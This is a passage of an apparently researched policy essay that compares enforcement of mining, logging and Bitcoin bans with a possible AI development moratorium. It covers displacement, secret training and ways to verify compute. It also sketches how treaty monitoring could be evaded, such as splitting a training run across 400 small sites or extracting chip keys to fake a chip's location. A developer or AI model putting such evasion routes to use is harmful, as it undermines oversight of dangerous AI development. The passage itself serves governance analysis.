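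The ban may not have caused all of the fall in turbidity. The water was exceptionally muddy the year before the ban, and turbidity in 2017 only returned to its 2014 and 2015 level. With about twelve readings a year, one very bad month can also distort the average. The highest reading in the series, 325 NTU, would by itself add 27 NTU to a year's average. But 2018 had the lowest yearly average in the series, 15 NTU, so turbidity seems to have done more than return to normal.

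Other measurements from the same plant are less encouraging. The water's colour improved most between 2014 and 2015, well before the ban. The weight of solid particles in the water was lower in 2017–2019 than in 2016, but higher than in 2014 and 2015. Bawa and colleagues had no data on mercury or other heavy metals. They also didn't compare the Anuru with a similar river without mining, so they couldn't separate the effect of the ban from that of, say, a drier year.

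Rivers elsewhere in the country also appear to have become clearer. The Water Resources Commission, which monitored 41 stations, reported that turbidity fell considerably after the ban. Its readings for the Offin River fell from 1,508 and 4,150 NTU in 2016 to 11 NTU in 2018. The state water company credited the ban with clearer water in the Birim and Densu rivers.

The Pra took longer to clear. In February 2018, ten months into the ban and six months after Operation Vanguard began, it was muddier than it had been in February 2016. It was much clearer by July and stayed that way for at least a year, including the first seven months after the government lifted the ban. By February 2020 it was almost as muddy as before. Bawa and colleagues suggest that the government had relaxed its efforts. These are single readings, and heavy rain can also muddy a river, but this pattern is what we would expect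 if miners left under pressure and came back when it eased.

The rivers were still polluted even at their cleanest. Samples from eight mining areas in July 2018 contained a lot of suspended sediment, a sign of waste water from illegal mines as well as run-off from the land. Water quality in the Pra basin was only slightly better than in 2013. There was little mercury in the water but more in the riverbed, where mercury from past mining can remain for a long time.

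The ban probably reduced mining in some rivers for a year or two, but a lot of mining continued. Both findings could be true if miners moved from rivers to inland pits or to rivers with fewer soldiers.

### Who paid for it

The ban cost miners income, and the losses spread to people who sold to them. Tei-Kumadoe describes a baker in Kyebi, a mining town in the Eastern Region, whose oven had been cold for weeks when he visited in March 2019 because her customers had lost their income from mining. She was collecting firewood to get by, and her daughter had put her higher education on hold. In Tarkwa, in the west, two young women who had supported their families through mining had to ask their husbands for money. A few interviews can't establish how common such losses were. Tei-Kumadoe also reports that crime rose in mining communities after the ban.

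The small-scale miners' association claimed that the industry lost over $500 million in the first nine months, according to Starr FM's *Ban on small scale mining* (2017). That is about 400,000 ounces at the 2017 gold price. Recorded output for all of 2017 fell by only about 260,000 ounces, worth some $330 million, so the claim looks high unless sales outside official channels also fell.

The ban fell hardest on the miners who obeyed it. Licensed miners had registered sites and bank loans, and the authorities knew where to find them, while unlicensed crews could move into the forest and keep digging. A moratorium on AI would also bind the most visible developers first, but those developers do nearly all the frontier work. In this respect, Ghana's experience makes an AI moratorium look harder to enforce than it would be, at least in its early years.

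### The case that the ban succeeded

Oxford Business Group, which publishes reports for investors, wrote that the scheme was "widely regarded as having been successful". It quoted a regional finance officer at Newmont, the American gold-mining company, who called the ban "a good first step" and hoped that lifting it would improve tax income, safety and the environment. The ban didn't apply to Newmont, which mines on a large scale, and illegal miners are a nuisance to companies like it. The envoys of the United States and Australia, which both have large mining companies in Ghana, also publicly backed the crackdown.

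Hilson and Maconachie argue that the environmental case for the ban was partly a cover for clearing land for multinational companies, which pay the government taxes and fees. In 2017, while small-scale miners were under orders to stop, the Minerals Commission granted large-scale companies 25 prospecting licences and three mining leases. The evidence for this motive is mostly timing and interviews with unnamed officials, so it isn't conclusive.

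The better argument for success is that a moratorium is supposed to give a government time, and Ghana's government used it to write stricter rules and vet miners before letting them back. But Amewu had set a more ambitious goal at the meeting in May 2017, when he told the miners that the government would use the six months to remove all foreigners and unlicensed people from small-scale mining and to end the use of harmful chemicals and mining near rivers. After twenty months it had done none of these things completely. Crawford and Botchwey conclude that the campaign failed "spectacularly", mainly because officials and their business partners were profiting from illegal mining.

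### From the 2021 operation to NAIMOS

In April 2021 the same government sent soldiers back to the rivers in Operation Halt, and the lands minister suspended prospecting "with or without legal authorization" in forest reserves, according to The Ghana Report's *Gov’t bans prospecting in all forest reserves*. But in December 2025, Reuters' *Ghana bans mining in forest reserves to curb environmental damage* described Ghana as battling a surge in poorly regulated small-scale mining that was destroying cocoa farms and setting off protests.

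By then Mahama was president again, and in 2025 his government had created the National Anti-Illegal Mining Operations Secretariat (NAIMOS), a permanent body to run the raids. In October 2026 its director of operations, Colonel Kwame Sam Appiah, said his teams had carried out 738 operations in eight regions between 13 June and 30 September. Graphic Online's *Anti-galamsey task force destroys 1,970 chanfangs in 4 months* (2026) reports that they destroyed 1,970 chanfangs, the engine-driven machines many illegal miners use, and more than 800 makeshift structures, and recovered 74 firearms. A lands ministry statement, *NAIMOS Intensifies Fight Against Galamsey, Targets Two More Rivers Before Year-End* (2026), also lists more than 100 excavators and hundreds of arrests.

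That is about 18 chanfangs a day, much faster than any pace on record for Operation Vanguard. Whether it is fast enough depends on how quickly miners replace the machines, and with gold at nearly three times its 2017 price, they can afford to replace many. Such counts can also mislead. The 544 excavators that left in April 2017 were over five times as many as NAIMOS seized in those three and a half months, yet the rivers were still full of mud the following winter.

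Appiah said that success would depend on whether cleared areas stayed secure, illegal activity declined, court cases moved forward and the environment measurably recovered. Most of the figures he presented covered raids and equipment rather than these outcomes. He said NAIMOS would work with environmental and water institutions to assess its impact. Gold sales won't help much in judging success, because the government has since set up a new state buyer, GoldBod, and a rise in recorded output may only mean that less gold is being smuggled.

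Reports from the rivers are mixed. NAIMOS's river campaign, Operation Water Shield, began on the Birim and moved on to the Ankobra, and Appiah said at a briefing that "gradually, we are winning the war", according to the Ghanaian Times' *NAIMOS winning war against galamsey* (2026). At the end of September, however, a team on the Pra found that miners had diverted parts of the river and filled it with silt, according to *NAIMOS seizes 10 excavators in raid on sites blocking River Pra’s flow* (2026). A few days after Appiah's briefing, a team raided a site near the Ankobra, destroyed 28 chanfangs and 19 water pumps, and saw signs of recent excavator work, according to *NAIMOS seizes 22 Chanfang machines in Eshaem operation targeting galamsey supply networks* (2026). The miners there may have returned after an earlier raid, or NAIMOS may not have reached that stretch before.

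Appiah acknowledged that the army can't stay everywhere. He plans to clear the worst areas and then hand them over to other security agencies, the Forestry Commission and local communities. A new river unit, which NAIMOS wants to set up with the navy, would help them. Graphic Online's *NAIMOS to deploy specially trained personnel into Atewa forest* reports plans for patrols on the Ankobra to keep miners from coming back. Operation Vanguard's gains on the Pra lasted less than two years, so no one can tell until 2028 whether the patrols have done better.

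## Where banned activity goes: other places and hidden sites

Some of Ghana's miners may have moved away from the rivers during the ban, but nobody tracked where they went. In Peru, researchers used satellite images to study a similar crackdown and found that many of the miners had moved to the other side of the road.

### Operation Mercury in Peru

Madre de Dios, a region in the Peruvian Amazon, has around 50,000 small-scale gold miners, who account for at least half of its economy. Mongabay (2023) takes these figures from a study by the American aid agency USAID, which also found that 90% of the mining was illegal or informal. The worst damage was in La Pampa, a zone of about 1,000 km² next to the Tambopata National Reserve. The Interoceanic Highway, which links Peru's Pacific ports to Brazil, runs along La Pampa. The law prohibits mining south of the highway to protect the reserve, but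 miners north of it can mostly work legally on plots that the state has assigned to mining.

In February 2019 the government sent 1,200 police officers, 300 soldiers and 70 prosecutors to La Pampa. They evicted the miners, destroyed their equipment, set up three bases and kept up the raids. This force was nearly four times the size of Ghana's Operation Vanguard and had to control one zone instead of three regions.

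Dartmouth's *‘Operation Mercury’ Curbed Illegal Gold Mining in Peru* (2023) describes how the geologist Evan Dethier and his colleagues measured the results with satellite data from 2016 to 2021. They looked at nine mining areas: four that the operation targeted, two legal areas across the highway, and three distant areas where the government had not intervened. The distant areas served as controls, because a general cause, such as a higher gold price, should have changed mining there too. The team could tell which sites were active because mining stirs up sediment that turns the ponds yellow, and the water clears when the miners leave.

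Mining fell by 70–90% in the areas targeted by Peru's armed forces. Mining ponds there had been growing by 33–90% a year before the operation and shrank by 4–5% a year afterwards, according to NASA LCLUC's *Peru’s National-Level armed forces intervention on illegal mining yields positive effects* (2023). But outside the targeted areas, ponds grew by 42–83%. In the northwest of La Pampa, where mining was legal, they also turned 43% yellower.

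Luis Fernández, one of Dethier's co-authors, told Mongabay that the miners had moved across the road very quickly and that "there was no deterrent effect". The government had partly intended the move, since it wanted miners to go to the legal zones. But legal miners also clear forest and use mercury, so the damage continued on the other side of the highway.

### How much of the mining moved

Forest grew back in the targeted areas at 1–3 km² a year, while the legal areas lost 3–5 km² a year. Mongabay concluded that the new losses had more than offset the progress, but that comparison leaves out the forest that miners would have cleared in La Pampa without the operation.

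A displacement ratio takes this into account. Let T be the amount of activity in the targeted area and E the amount elsewhere. A subscript 1 marks what happened, and a subscript 0 marks what would have happened without the crackdown. The ratio is

D = (E₁ − E₀) / (T₀ − T₁).

D is 0 if none of the suppressed activity reappeared elsewhere and 1 if all of it did, meaning the crackdown changed only the location. A negative D means that activity elsewhere fell too. Nobody can observe E₀ or T₀, so any estimate of D depends on a counterfactual, a guess about what would have happened without the crackdown.

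For La Pampa, a reasonable starting point is the rate of forest loss just before the operation. *Illegal Gold Mining in the Peruvian Amazon* (2022), a report by the satellite monitoring project MAAP, puts it at 149 hectares a month, or 17.9 km² a year. The report, which covers the period up to the end of 2021, gives a rate of 6.5 hectares a month, or 0.8 km² a year, after the operation. The table combines these rates with the losses in the legal areas, and its counterfactuals are assumptions.

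| Without the operation | Loss avoided in La Pampa, km² a year | Extra loss in legal areas, km² a year | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Pampa continues at its old rate, legal areas lose nothing | 17.1 | 3–5 | 0.18–0.29 |
| La Pampa slows to half its old rate, legal areas lose nothing | 8.2 | 3–5 | 0.37–0.61 |
| La Pampa continues at its old rate, legal areas lose 2 km² anyway | 17.1 | 1–3 | 0.06–0.18 |

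Under all of these assumptions, the operation prevented more forest clearing than it caused. The old rate may be too high a baseline, since 2017 and 2018 were crisis years and miners eventually run out of good ground. The 3–5 km² figure is also ambiguous. NASA LCLUC presents it as an increase in clearing, whereas Mongabay presents it as the total cleared, part of which would have been cleared anyway.

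Some miners also moved beyond the legal areas. Forest loss from mining rose by 128% in four Indigenous communities and doubled at two new sites, Pariamanu and Chaspa. MAAP's totals for three of the communities suggest an increase there of roughly 3.5 km² a year. Adding all of it to the first row of the table would raise D to between about 0.4 and 0.5. That is probably too high, because the rising gold price would have drawn some miners to these places even without a crackdown.

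Illegal mining increased only in some places. In other protected buffer zones, forest loss fell by 81%, which is hard to reconcile with Fernández's view that the operation deterred nobody outside La Pampa. The government may have raided those sites as well, or the miners there may have expected to be raided next. Across all the illegal sites in the report, forest loss fell from 279 to 105 hectares a month. Without La Pampa, the total still fell from 130 to about 98.

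Forest loss misses some mining, because miners can rework old pits without cutting down trees. If many of the displaced miners did this on legal land, the true ratio was higher than the table suggests. Still, at an earlier stage of their research, Dethier's team found that the total area of active illegal mining had halved from its 2019 peak, according to AGU's *Illegal gold mining continues to harm Amazon ecosystem*. So a good deal of the mining seems to have stopped for a while, though much of it moved.

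### After the troops left

The police and soldiers stayed in large numbers until March 2020, when the government redeployed them to respond to the COVID-19 pandemic. Raids continued until late that year with fewer people and less money. National spending on reducing illegal mining fell from 33 million soles in 2019 to 8.4 million soles (about $2.2 million) in 2023. Miners had largely abandoned the targeted areas for two years, but by January 2023 they were back. Mongabay reported that La Pampa had five times as much mining infrastructure as in 2020, and that more powerful criminal groups had moved in.

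By 2025 miners had moved into the Tambopata reserve itself. They cleared more than 400 hectares there that year, exceeding the previous peak in 2016 and 2017. Amazon Conservation's *Illegal Mining Is Once Again Pushing Deeper* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 people were mining in the reserve, some of them near state control posts. It attributes the increase to record gold prices, weaker laws against organized crime and tight enforcement budgets.

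The government has responded with more raids. It carried out over 200 operations in Madre de Dios in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mongabay's *Perú* (2026). In one four-day raid in September, prosecutors and the navy destroyed 100 dredges and 200 camps inside the reserve, but reported no arrests. Frank Almanza, who coordinates Peru's environmental prosecutors, said he believed illegal mining was increasing. In November the government said it had recovered 95% of the 1,041 hectares that miners had damaged in Tambopata, according to Actualidad Ambiental's *Gobierno asegura haber recuperado el 95 % de áreas afectadas por minería* (2026). Miners can return to recovered land with their machines, as they did in La Pampa.

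Raids seem to work only briefly when forces don't stay afterward. The armed forces of Colombia and Brazil, along with other agencies, raided gold miners on the border between the two countries in May and November 2025. On the Colombian side, forest loss fell for about two months each time and then rose again, according to MAAP's *Transboundary illegal gold mining*. By contrast, the permanent bases in La Pampa kept most miners away for about two years.

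### The ban in eastern Congo

Peru's miners had land across the highway where mining was legal. In eastern Congo, the government closed the legal mines too, and many miners kept mining in secret.

On 9 September 2010 President Joseph Kabila halted small-scale mining in the provinces of North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema. He said he wanted to cut off the income of armed groups and bring miners into organized cooperatives. The mines minister first announced that the ban would end in October, but it lasted until 10 March 2011. Zingg Wimmer and Hilgert (2011) report in *Bisie. A one-year snapshot of the DRC’s principal cassiterite mine* that production fell considerably during the ban.

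Geenen, Kamundala and Iragi, in *Le pari qui paralysait*, draw on more than 100 interviews, mainly in the gold towns of South Kivu. They found that some miners got back into the closed mines by paying the soldiers and police who guarded them, usually $100 to $300 a week, an arrangement known as "coopération". Others dug at night and risked a fine of $50 to $300, which went to the officers who caught them. Owners whose pits were already producing gold were the most willing to take these risks. One kept 32 men at work and paid $400 a week to the mines police and the army, with further payments to other officials.

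The ban had little effect on the armed groups it was supposed to weaken. The government closed the mines it could reach, which were mostly outside rebel control. The FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group, kept control of nearly all its mining sites around the towns, and work there never stopped. Miners in the town of Kamituga said they might go to the rebel sites if the ban continued.

Mining in secret was also more dangerous. A miner who had paid the guards could enter any pit, even someone else's, and the owner could hardly complain to the police. Nor could the miner make the guards keep their side of the bargain. In November 2010, a soldier in Kamituga let miners in for about $40 each. When one of them came out with a rich load of ore, the soldier tried to seize it and shot him dead. The killing set off a protest, during which someone fired into the crowd, and four people died in all.

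The ban also interrupted a pilot project that the tin industry had begun to trace ore from the mine to the buyer, so that companies could avoid financing armed groups. The project's staff had to leave the site, and the trading houses whose payments funded it stopped trading.

### Tin slowed down, gold did not

Before Kabila lifted the ban, buyers had started a boycott of their own. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in July 2010, required companies to investigate and disclose whether their minerals came from Congo's conflict zones. Many found it easier to buy elsewhere. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, stopped buying there, according to Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*

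The boycott slowed the mining of tin, tantalum and tungsten. Their ores are bulky and contain waste rock that a smelter has to remove, so they are hard to smuggle. Chinese buyers still bought some, but at a large discount. Gold is easy to hide, and smugglers kept carrying it over the eastern border. Satellite images showed that forest clearing slowed around the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines but not around the gold mines.

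Violence then rose in the gold areas. Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, explain this using the "stationary bandit", an armed group that taxes a mine every week and so has a reason to protect the miners. If the ore no longer sells, the group may instead loot nearby villages or fight another group for a gold mine.

The effect seems to have lasted. *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) compares territories that the policy affected directly with other parts of eastern Congo from 2004 to 2022. In affected territories with an average number of gold mines, violent events became 69% more likely. The paper found no measurable effect from tin, tantalum or tungsten mines. Its estimate covers Kabila's ban, the American law and the boycott together. The ban lasted only six months of the twelve years after 2010, so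 most of the increase probably came from the law and the boycott.

AI somewhat resembles both kinds of mineral, since a frontier training run is bulky like tin but the finished weights are as portable as gold.

### Mahogany and the timing of enforcement

Brazil was once the main exporter of mahogany. It restricted the trade from the 1990s and eventually prohibited it, but loggers kept cutting and selling the wood. Chimeli and Soares (2017), in *The Use of Violence in Illegal Markets*, found that violence then increased in areas where mahogany grows, relative to other parts of the country. A likely reason is that people in an illegal trade can't go to court over a stolen load or an unpaid bill, so some settle these disputes with guns.

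The relative increase in violence faded in the late 2000s, as the illegal trade did. Until 2008 the government couldn't track illegal logging well enough to hold companies responsible, according to the American Economic Association, and established companies that probably knew they were trading illegal wood had no reason to stop. The prohibition was in force the whole time, but homicides began to fall as the government got better at detecting who was breaking it. Mahogany areas may differ from the rest of Brazil in other ways, but an unrelated cause is unlikely to have risen and fallen with the trade.

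### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

The closest precedent involving computing is China's June 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and whoever finds an answer first earns new bitcoins. The number of guesses per second is the hashrate. A large operation may fill a warehouse with these machines, so it uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat, much like an AI data centre.

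China had the largest share of the world's hashrate before the crackdown. Its recorded hashrate dropped to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30.47 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second in September, as Forkast reported. By January 2022 China had an estimated 21.11% of the world total, second to the United States with 37.84%, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

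Bitcoin mining in China may never have stopped. The estimates depend on where miners appear to connect from, and the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that miners probably hid behind foreign proxies, computers that pass on their internet traffic, until they felt safe. The estimate of zero is more likely to have been a measurement error than a complete halt, because miners could not have rebuilt a fifth of the world industry in a month.

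Four years after the ban, China was still third in Bitcoin mining, behind the United States and Russia. Bitcoin News reported that the mining company Luxor put China's share at about 14% in late 2025, or 145 exahashes per second. Particle.news' *China Reemerges as No. 3 Bitcoin Mining Power* notes that Luxor works from data on mining pools, machine sales and the software the machines run, and that its results can shift with its methods. If these estimates are right, China's share had fallen by a third since January 2022, but its hashrate was nearly five times as high as in September 2021. Electricity use would have grown less than the hashrate, because newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity.

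Even so, 145 exahashes per second would take about 3 to 4 gigawatts if the machines use 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, as recent models typically do. A training run on 100,000 H100s would need roughly 0.14 gigawatts, including cooling. On these figures, miners in a country with a powerful state and a largely state-owned grid are using over twenty times as much electricity as a very large training run, despite a ban. This is probably the most worrying comparison for supporters of an AI moratorium, although local officials may know about many of the sites and tolerate them.

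A ban on Bitcoin mining in one country is also unusually prone to displacement. The Bitcoin software issues new coins at a fixed rate, however many machines compete for them. If half the machines shut down, the software makes the puzzle easier, and each remaining machine earns about twice as many coins. This gives miners elsewhere a reason to buy more machines, including those that Chinese miners no longer dare to run. The displacement ratio should therefore end up close to 1, apart from any effect of losing unusually cheap Chinese electricity. Closing Ghana's gold pits does not increase the amount of gold that foreign miners get from their existing equipment.

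### Would an AI moratorium push development abroad or underground?

Critics of a moratorium predict that it would push AI development both into other countries and into hidden labs. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay from September 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose expected illegal labs to appear inside the countries that paused and to train their models remotely on hardware in countries that hadn't. She also expected the researchers who cared least about safety to leave for labs in countries without a pause. The illegal labs would probably put less effort into safety than legal ones do.

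*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a broader case against restricting who can build AI. They argue that people with bad intentions would ignore the rules and that monitoring data centres would become less practical as training became cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep the restrictions working. They would rather prepare society to withstand misuse of AI.

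The record from Congo supports part of this argument. The ban there stopped the tracing project while rebels went on mining, and the people who kept digging had no one to enforce their agreements. Developers on a secret AI project would similarly find it hard to invite outside testers, publish their failures or let worried employees speak up. The project would also tend to attract people who thought the danger was exaggerated. But a secret model has few users, so criminals would have less opportunity to misuse it than a model on public sale. The greater danger would be that its developers lose control of it or use it against others.

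Whether a moratorium would do more harm than good then depends on two numbers. Let s be the share of development that continues, whether abroad or in secret, and k the danger of each unit of that development compared with open development today. If dangers simply add up, the moratorium lowers the total danger when

s × k < 1.

If a tenth of development survives a moratorium, it would have to be more than ten times as dangerous per unit to outweigh the benefit. If 60% survives, it would have to be more than 1.7 times as dangerous. Critics may be right that secret development is less safe (a higher k), but their argument also depends on a fairly large share of development surviving (s).

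This calculation is too simple for superintelligence, because one successful small project could be enough. Plan A accepts some hidden projects because it assumes they would be slow, but a developer who can move to another country may lose almost no time.

### Moving or hiding a training run

Belrose's illegal lab could move its work abroad without moving a data centre. If another country already has enough chips, engineers could rent them over the internet and start within days or weeks. Moving a data centre would take years, because someone has to find the land, the power and the chips. A moratorium in the United States alone would leave the rental option open, much as Operation Mercury left the north side of the highway open. A superintelligent AI built abroad would be as dangerous to Americans as one built at home, so a training run that moved would cancel the whole benefit of stopping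 it in the United States.

An agreement between the United States and China would cover far more of the world's chips. But the MIRI draft's export controls and sanctions would be slow to affect chips that other countries already own, so it would matter a lot how many chips were outside the agreement when it started.

A large training run is harder to hide within a country than Bitcoin machines are. A Bitcoin machine works alone and needs only a slow internet connection, so a miner can put ten in a shed and another ten in the next village. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. In a data centre, each chip may have a link of 400 gigabits a second, hundreds of times faster than an ordinary office connection.

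A developer might still try to copy the Bitcoin miners and train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI ceiling, within a year. This would take about 6,400 H100s running at half their peak speed, which could be divided into 400 groups of 16, each small enough to escape monitoring. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $200 million, which a large company could easily afford. But the developer would also have to find 400 sites, keep everyone who worked at them quiet, and train one model across all of them over slow connections. The last problem could be overcome, since engineers have trained smaller models across distant sites by letting the chips exchange results less often, but training would probably be much slower. Buying 6,400 chips without attracting attention would also be difficult.

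A government could avoid most of this trouble by putting all the chips in one building on a military base. It would have to hide the project only from foreign intelligence services, not from its own police. Critics' warnings about secret state programmes are therefore more plausible than their warnings about secret companies.

Brazil banned mahogany years before it could track the loggers, and the violence came in the intervening years. An AI moratorium could avoid that gap if governments located the chips before they banned anything, as in Plan A. A government that wanted to cheat would then have to hide its chips at the start, before it knew whether its rivals would keep to the deal.

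## What inspectors can see of a mine and of a training run

A government has to find an illegal mine or a secret training run before it can stop it. Open gold pits have become fairly easy to find, because software can pick them out in satellite images. An experiment in Colombia tested whether illegal mining falls when officials know where the pits are.

### Telling Colombian officials where the mines are

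Mining in Colombia is illegal outside a registered title, and 82% of the country's mined land lies outside one. The economist Santiago Saavedra trained a computer model to recognise mines from above. In *Technology and State Capacity*, Saavedra (2022) randomly divided 842 municipalities into four groups. For 200 of them, he wrote to the mayor, listing five places where the model had detected mining. For another 200, he sent the list to the air force, which provides surveillance for raids on illegal mines. For a further 200, he wrote to both without telling either about the other letter, and for the remaining 242 he wrote to nobody. He sent letters in September 2017, February 2019 and August 2021, with new locations each time.

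Saavedra asked the officials to check each place because the model made mistakes. Only half of the 752 places that mayors checked in 2017 and students later examined in sharper images contained a mine. To measure the effect on mining, he used United Nations experts' maps of gold mining in 110 of the municipalities. Before any results came in, he had registered the percentage of area mined illegally as his outcome in *Illegal activity's response to revealing its existence* (Saavedra, 2017), which made it harder to pick a more flattering outcome afterwards.

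The newest figures come from the International Economic Association's *Featured economist, February 2026* (2026), an interview with Saavedra. Illegal mining fell by 11 percentage points, but about half of that drop was mining that moved elsewhere, so the net reduction was five or six points. The 2022 paper put the net reduction at 7%, with slightly over a third of the mining displaced.

The paper gives the fall in illegal mining as 11%, while *Examining the Response to Revealing the Existence of Illegal Mining in Colombia*, a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action, which surveyed the mayors, also gives it as 11 percentage points. The paper's estimates cover map squares of one square kilometre, in which illegal mining averaged about 36% on the paper's measure. A fall of 11 points would therefore be nearly a third, while a fall of 11% would be only four points. The underlying estimates are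 in points, so the larger figure is probably correct.

In the squares that Saavedra had named in his letters, illegal mining fell by 8 to 15 points, depending on who received the letter. It fell by 12 to 16 points in the squares next to them. Farther away in the same municipalities, it rose by 3 to 6 points. The differences between writing to the mayor, the air force or both could be due to chance.

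The evidence is weaker for whole municipalities. The share of gold mining that was illegal fell by about 7 percentage points where both authorities got a letter, but this result is only marginally significant. Where only one got a letter, the share fell by less than 3 points, which could easily be chance. The experiment might also miss miners who moved to a municipality in the control group, which would make the letters look more effective than they were.

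### Why seeing a mine does not close it

After receiving a letter, a mayor in Colombia still has to order the illegal mine to suspend work and, if the miners ignore the order, report them to the national authorities, who can then seize or destroy the machines and start a court case. When Saavedra surveyed the municipalities in 2021, mayors who had received letters reported about twice as many complaints of illegal mining as the others. They also reported closing more mines, but the increase was not statistically significant.

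In 2017, 21 of the 400 mayors who received letters replied that they lacked the money or staff to visit the sites, and two said they were too afraid of armed groups to go. Others denied that the mine existed. When the model had wrongly detected a mine, mayors correctly answered that there was none 98% of the time. When there was an illegal mine, they confirmed it only 27% of the time, compared with 41% for legal mines. The air force's confirmation rates did not clearly differ between legal and illegal mines. Saavedra suspects that some mayors were protecting the miners, since illegal mines were no harder to confirm when they were newer or farther from the town hall.

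Yet the letters reduced mining, probably because they made officials and miners nervous. Letters with more correct locations didn't work noticeably better than letters with mistakes, so officials may have learned little about where the mines were, but they did learn that an outsider could check on them. Saavedra said in the IEA interview that miners now "know that someone else knows", which makes a penalty more likely if the authorities do nothing.

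Information doesn't always have this effect. The economist Gabriel Englander writes in the World Bank's *Failing and succeeding at reducing illegal extraction with information* that he has repeatedly looked for a drop in illegal fishing after better data became available, and found none. A regulator may never receive the data, or may have no fuel for its patrol boats. An AI inspectorate could face the same problem, because it could report a secret data centre but would depend on governments to shut it down.

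### How concentrated AI computing is

Ghana has over a million small-scale miners. Epoch AI, a research group, maps AI data centres much as Saavedra mapped mines. Its map covered 99 sites in late November 2026, most of them in the United States. Together, these sites can supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computing equipment, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

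The table lists the five that can supply the most power to their computers. Capacity is in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work.

| Data centre | Owner | Computing power supply, megawatts | Capacity, H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
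| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Ownership of AI computing capacity is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the capacity they use. Inspectors could therefore compare a developer's account of a training run with the records of the company that owns the chips.

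But a good deal of AI hardware is in places that no outsider has mapped. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in September that the 86 sites it covered held 44% of global capacity. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, and a government that could demand sales records and electricity bills would find much more of it than a research group can. Still, Epoch AI notes that the leading developers leave a lot of the world's capacity unused, so a moratorium that watched only those developers would miss hardware that someone else could train on.

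### What power use and satellite images show

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a grid connection or its own power plant, and enough cooling equipment to remove the heat. Epoch AI finds candidate sites in company announcements, news reports and other public sources, then examines satellite images and building permits (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). It often estimates a site's power from the visible cooling equipment. About 80% of the time the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the true figure for Colossus 2, estimated at 1,246 megawatts, could plausibly be anything from 890 to 1,740.

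These methods already work across borders. Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, without needing China to grant access. But most of the sites on its list belong to companies that advertise them, and nobody knows how well the methods would find a site whose owner wanted to hide it. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find even when nobody is hiding them.

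Whether that matters depends on how large a training run a moratorium allows. The table shows roughly what it would take to finish runs of different sizes in 90 days, assuming H100s run at half their peak speed and each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Training compute, FLOP | H100s needed | Power, megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 260 | 0.4 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,600 | 4 |
| 10²⁶ | 26,000 | 36 |
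| 10²⁷ | 260,000 | 360 |

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need one of the larger data centres in the world, which satellites would probably reveal. A run at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would need less than half a megawatt, which an ordinary commercial building could use without looking unusual. A low ceiling leaves more margin for safety, but inspectors can't enforce it with satellite images, which reveal only sites large enough for much bigger violations.

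The images also do not show what the computers are doing. A data centre may use the same machines to train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next, or split them between several customers.

### Counting chips and inspecting sites

Inspectors could track the chips instead of searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this approach, partly because only a few companies make the chips and partly because developers may become able to train one model across many small sites. Each country would declare its chips, and foreign inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Inspectors need no new technology for this, so they could start as soon as governments let them in.

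Alternatively, each chip could report its own location by answering signals from servers in known places. The delay would limit how far away the chip could be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server, since the signal has to travel there and back. Inspectors would then need fewer visits, and a country could keep the exact site private. But the chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. The method therefore requires new chips with better protection, or an extra processor attached to existing ones.

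Neither method finds undeclared chips. To estimate how many are missing, inspectors would have to compare their counts with manufacturers' records, which may not show where smuggled chips ended up. Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese computing power leave out smuggled chips. Missing even a small share of chips would matter. Plan A assumes that 1.5% of chips stay hidden. For the five data centres in the table above, that would be about 73,000 H100 equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The same percentage of the world's chips would be several times as many.

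Aaron Scher of MIRI, who is first author on its draft treaty, collects several precedents for inspection from other industries in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). He notes that the US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has ever used this right. Governments may hesitate to accuse one another without strong evidence, or may not want to invite an inspection in return. The same right in an AI treaty could also go unused.

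Military sites are the hardest to inspect. Barnett points out that a state may have many AI chips in secret military data centres and refuse to let a rival inspect them. A state with no hidden project would also have trouble proving that it has none. Police in Ghana can enter a forest reserve if they choose to, but foreign inspectors can enter an army base only if the army agrees. Better instruments won't remove this limit, because it is political.

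### Telling training from inference

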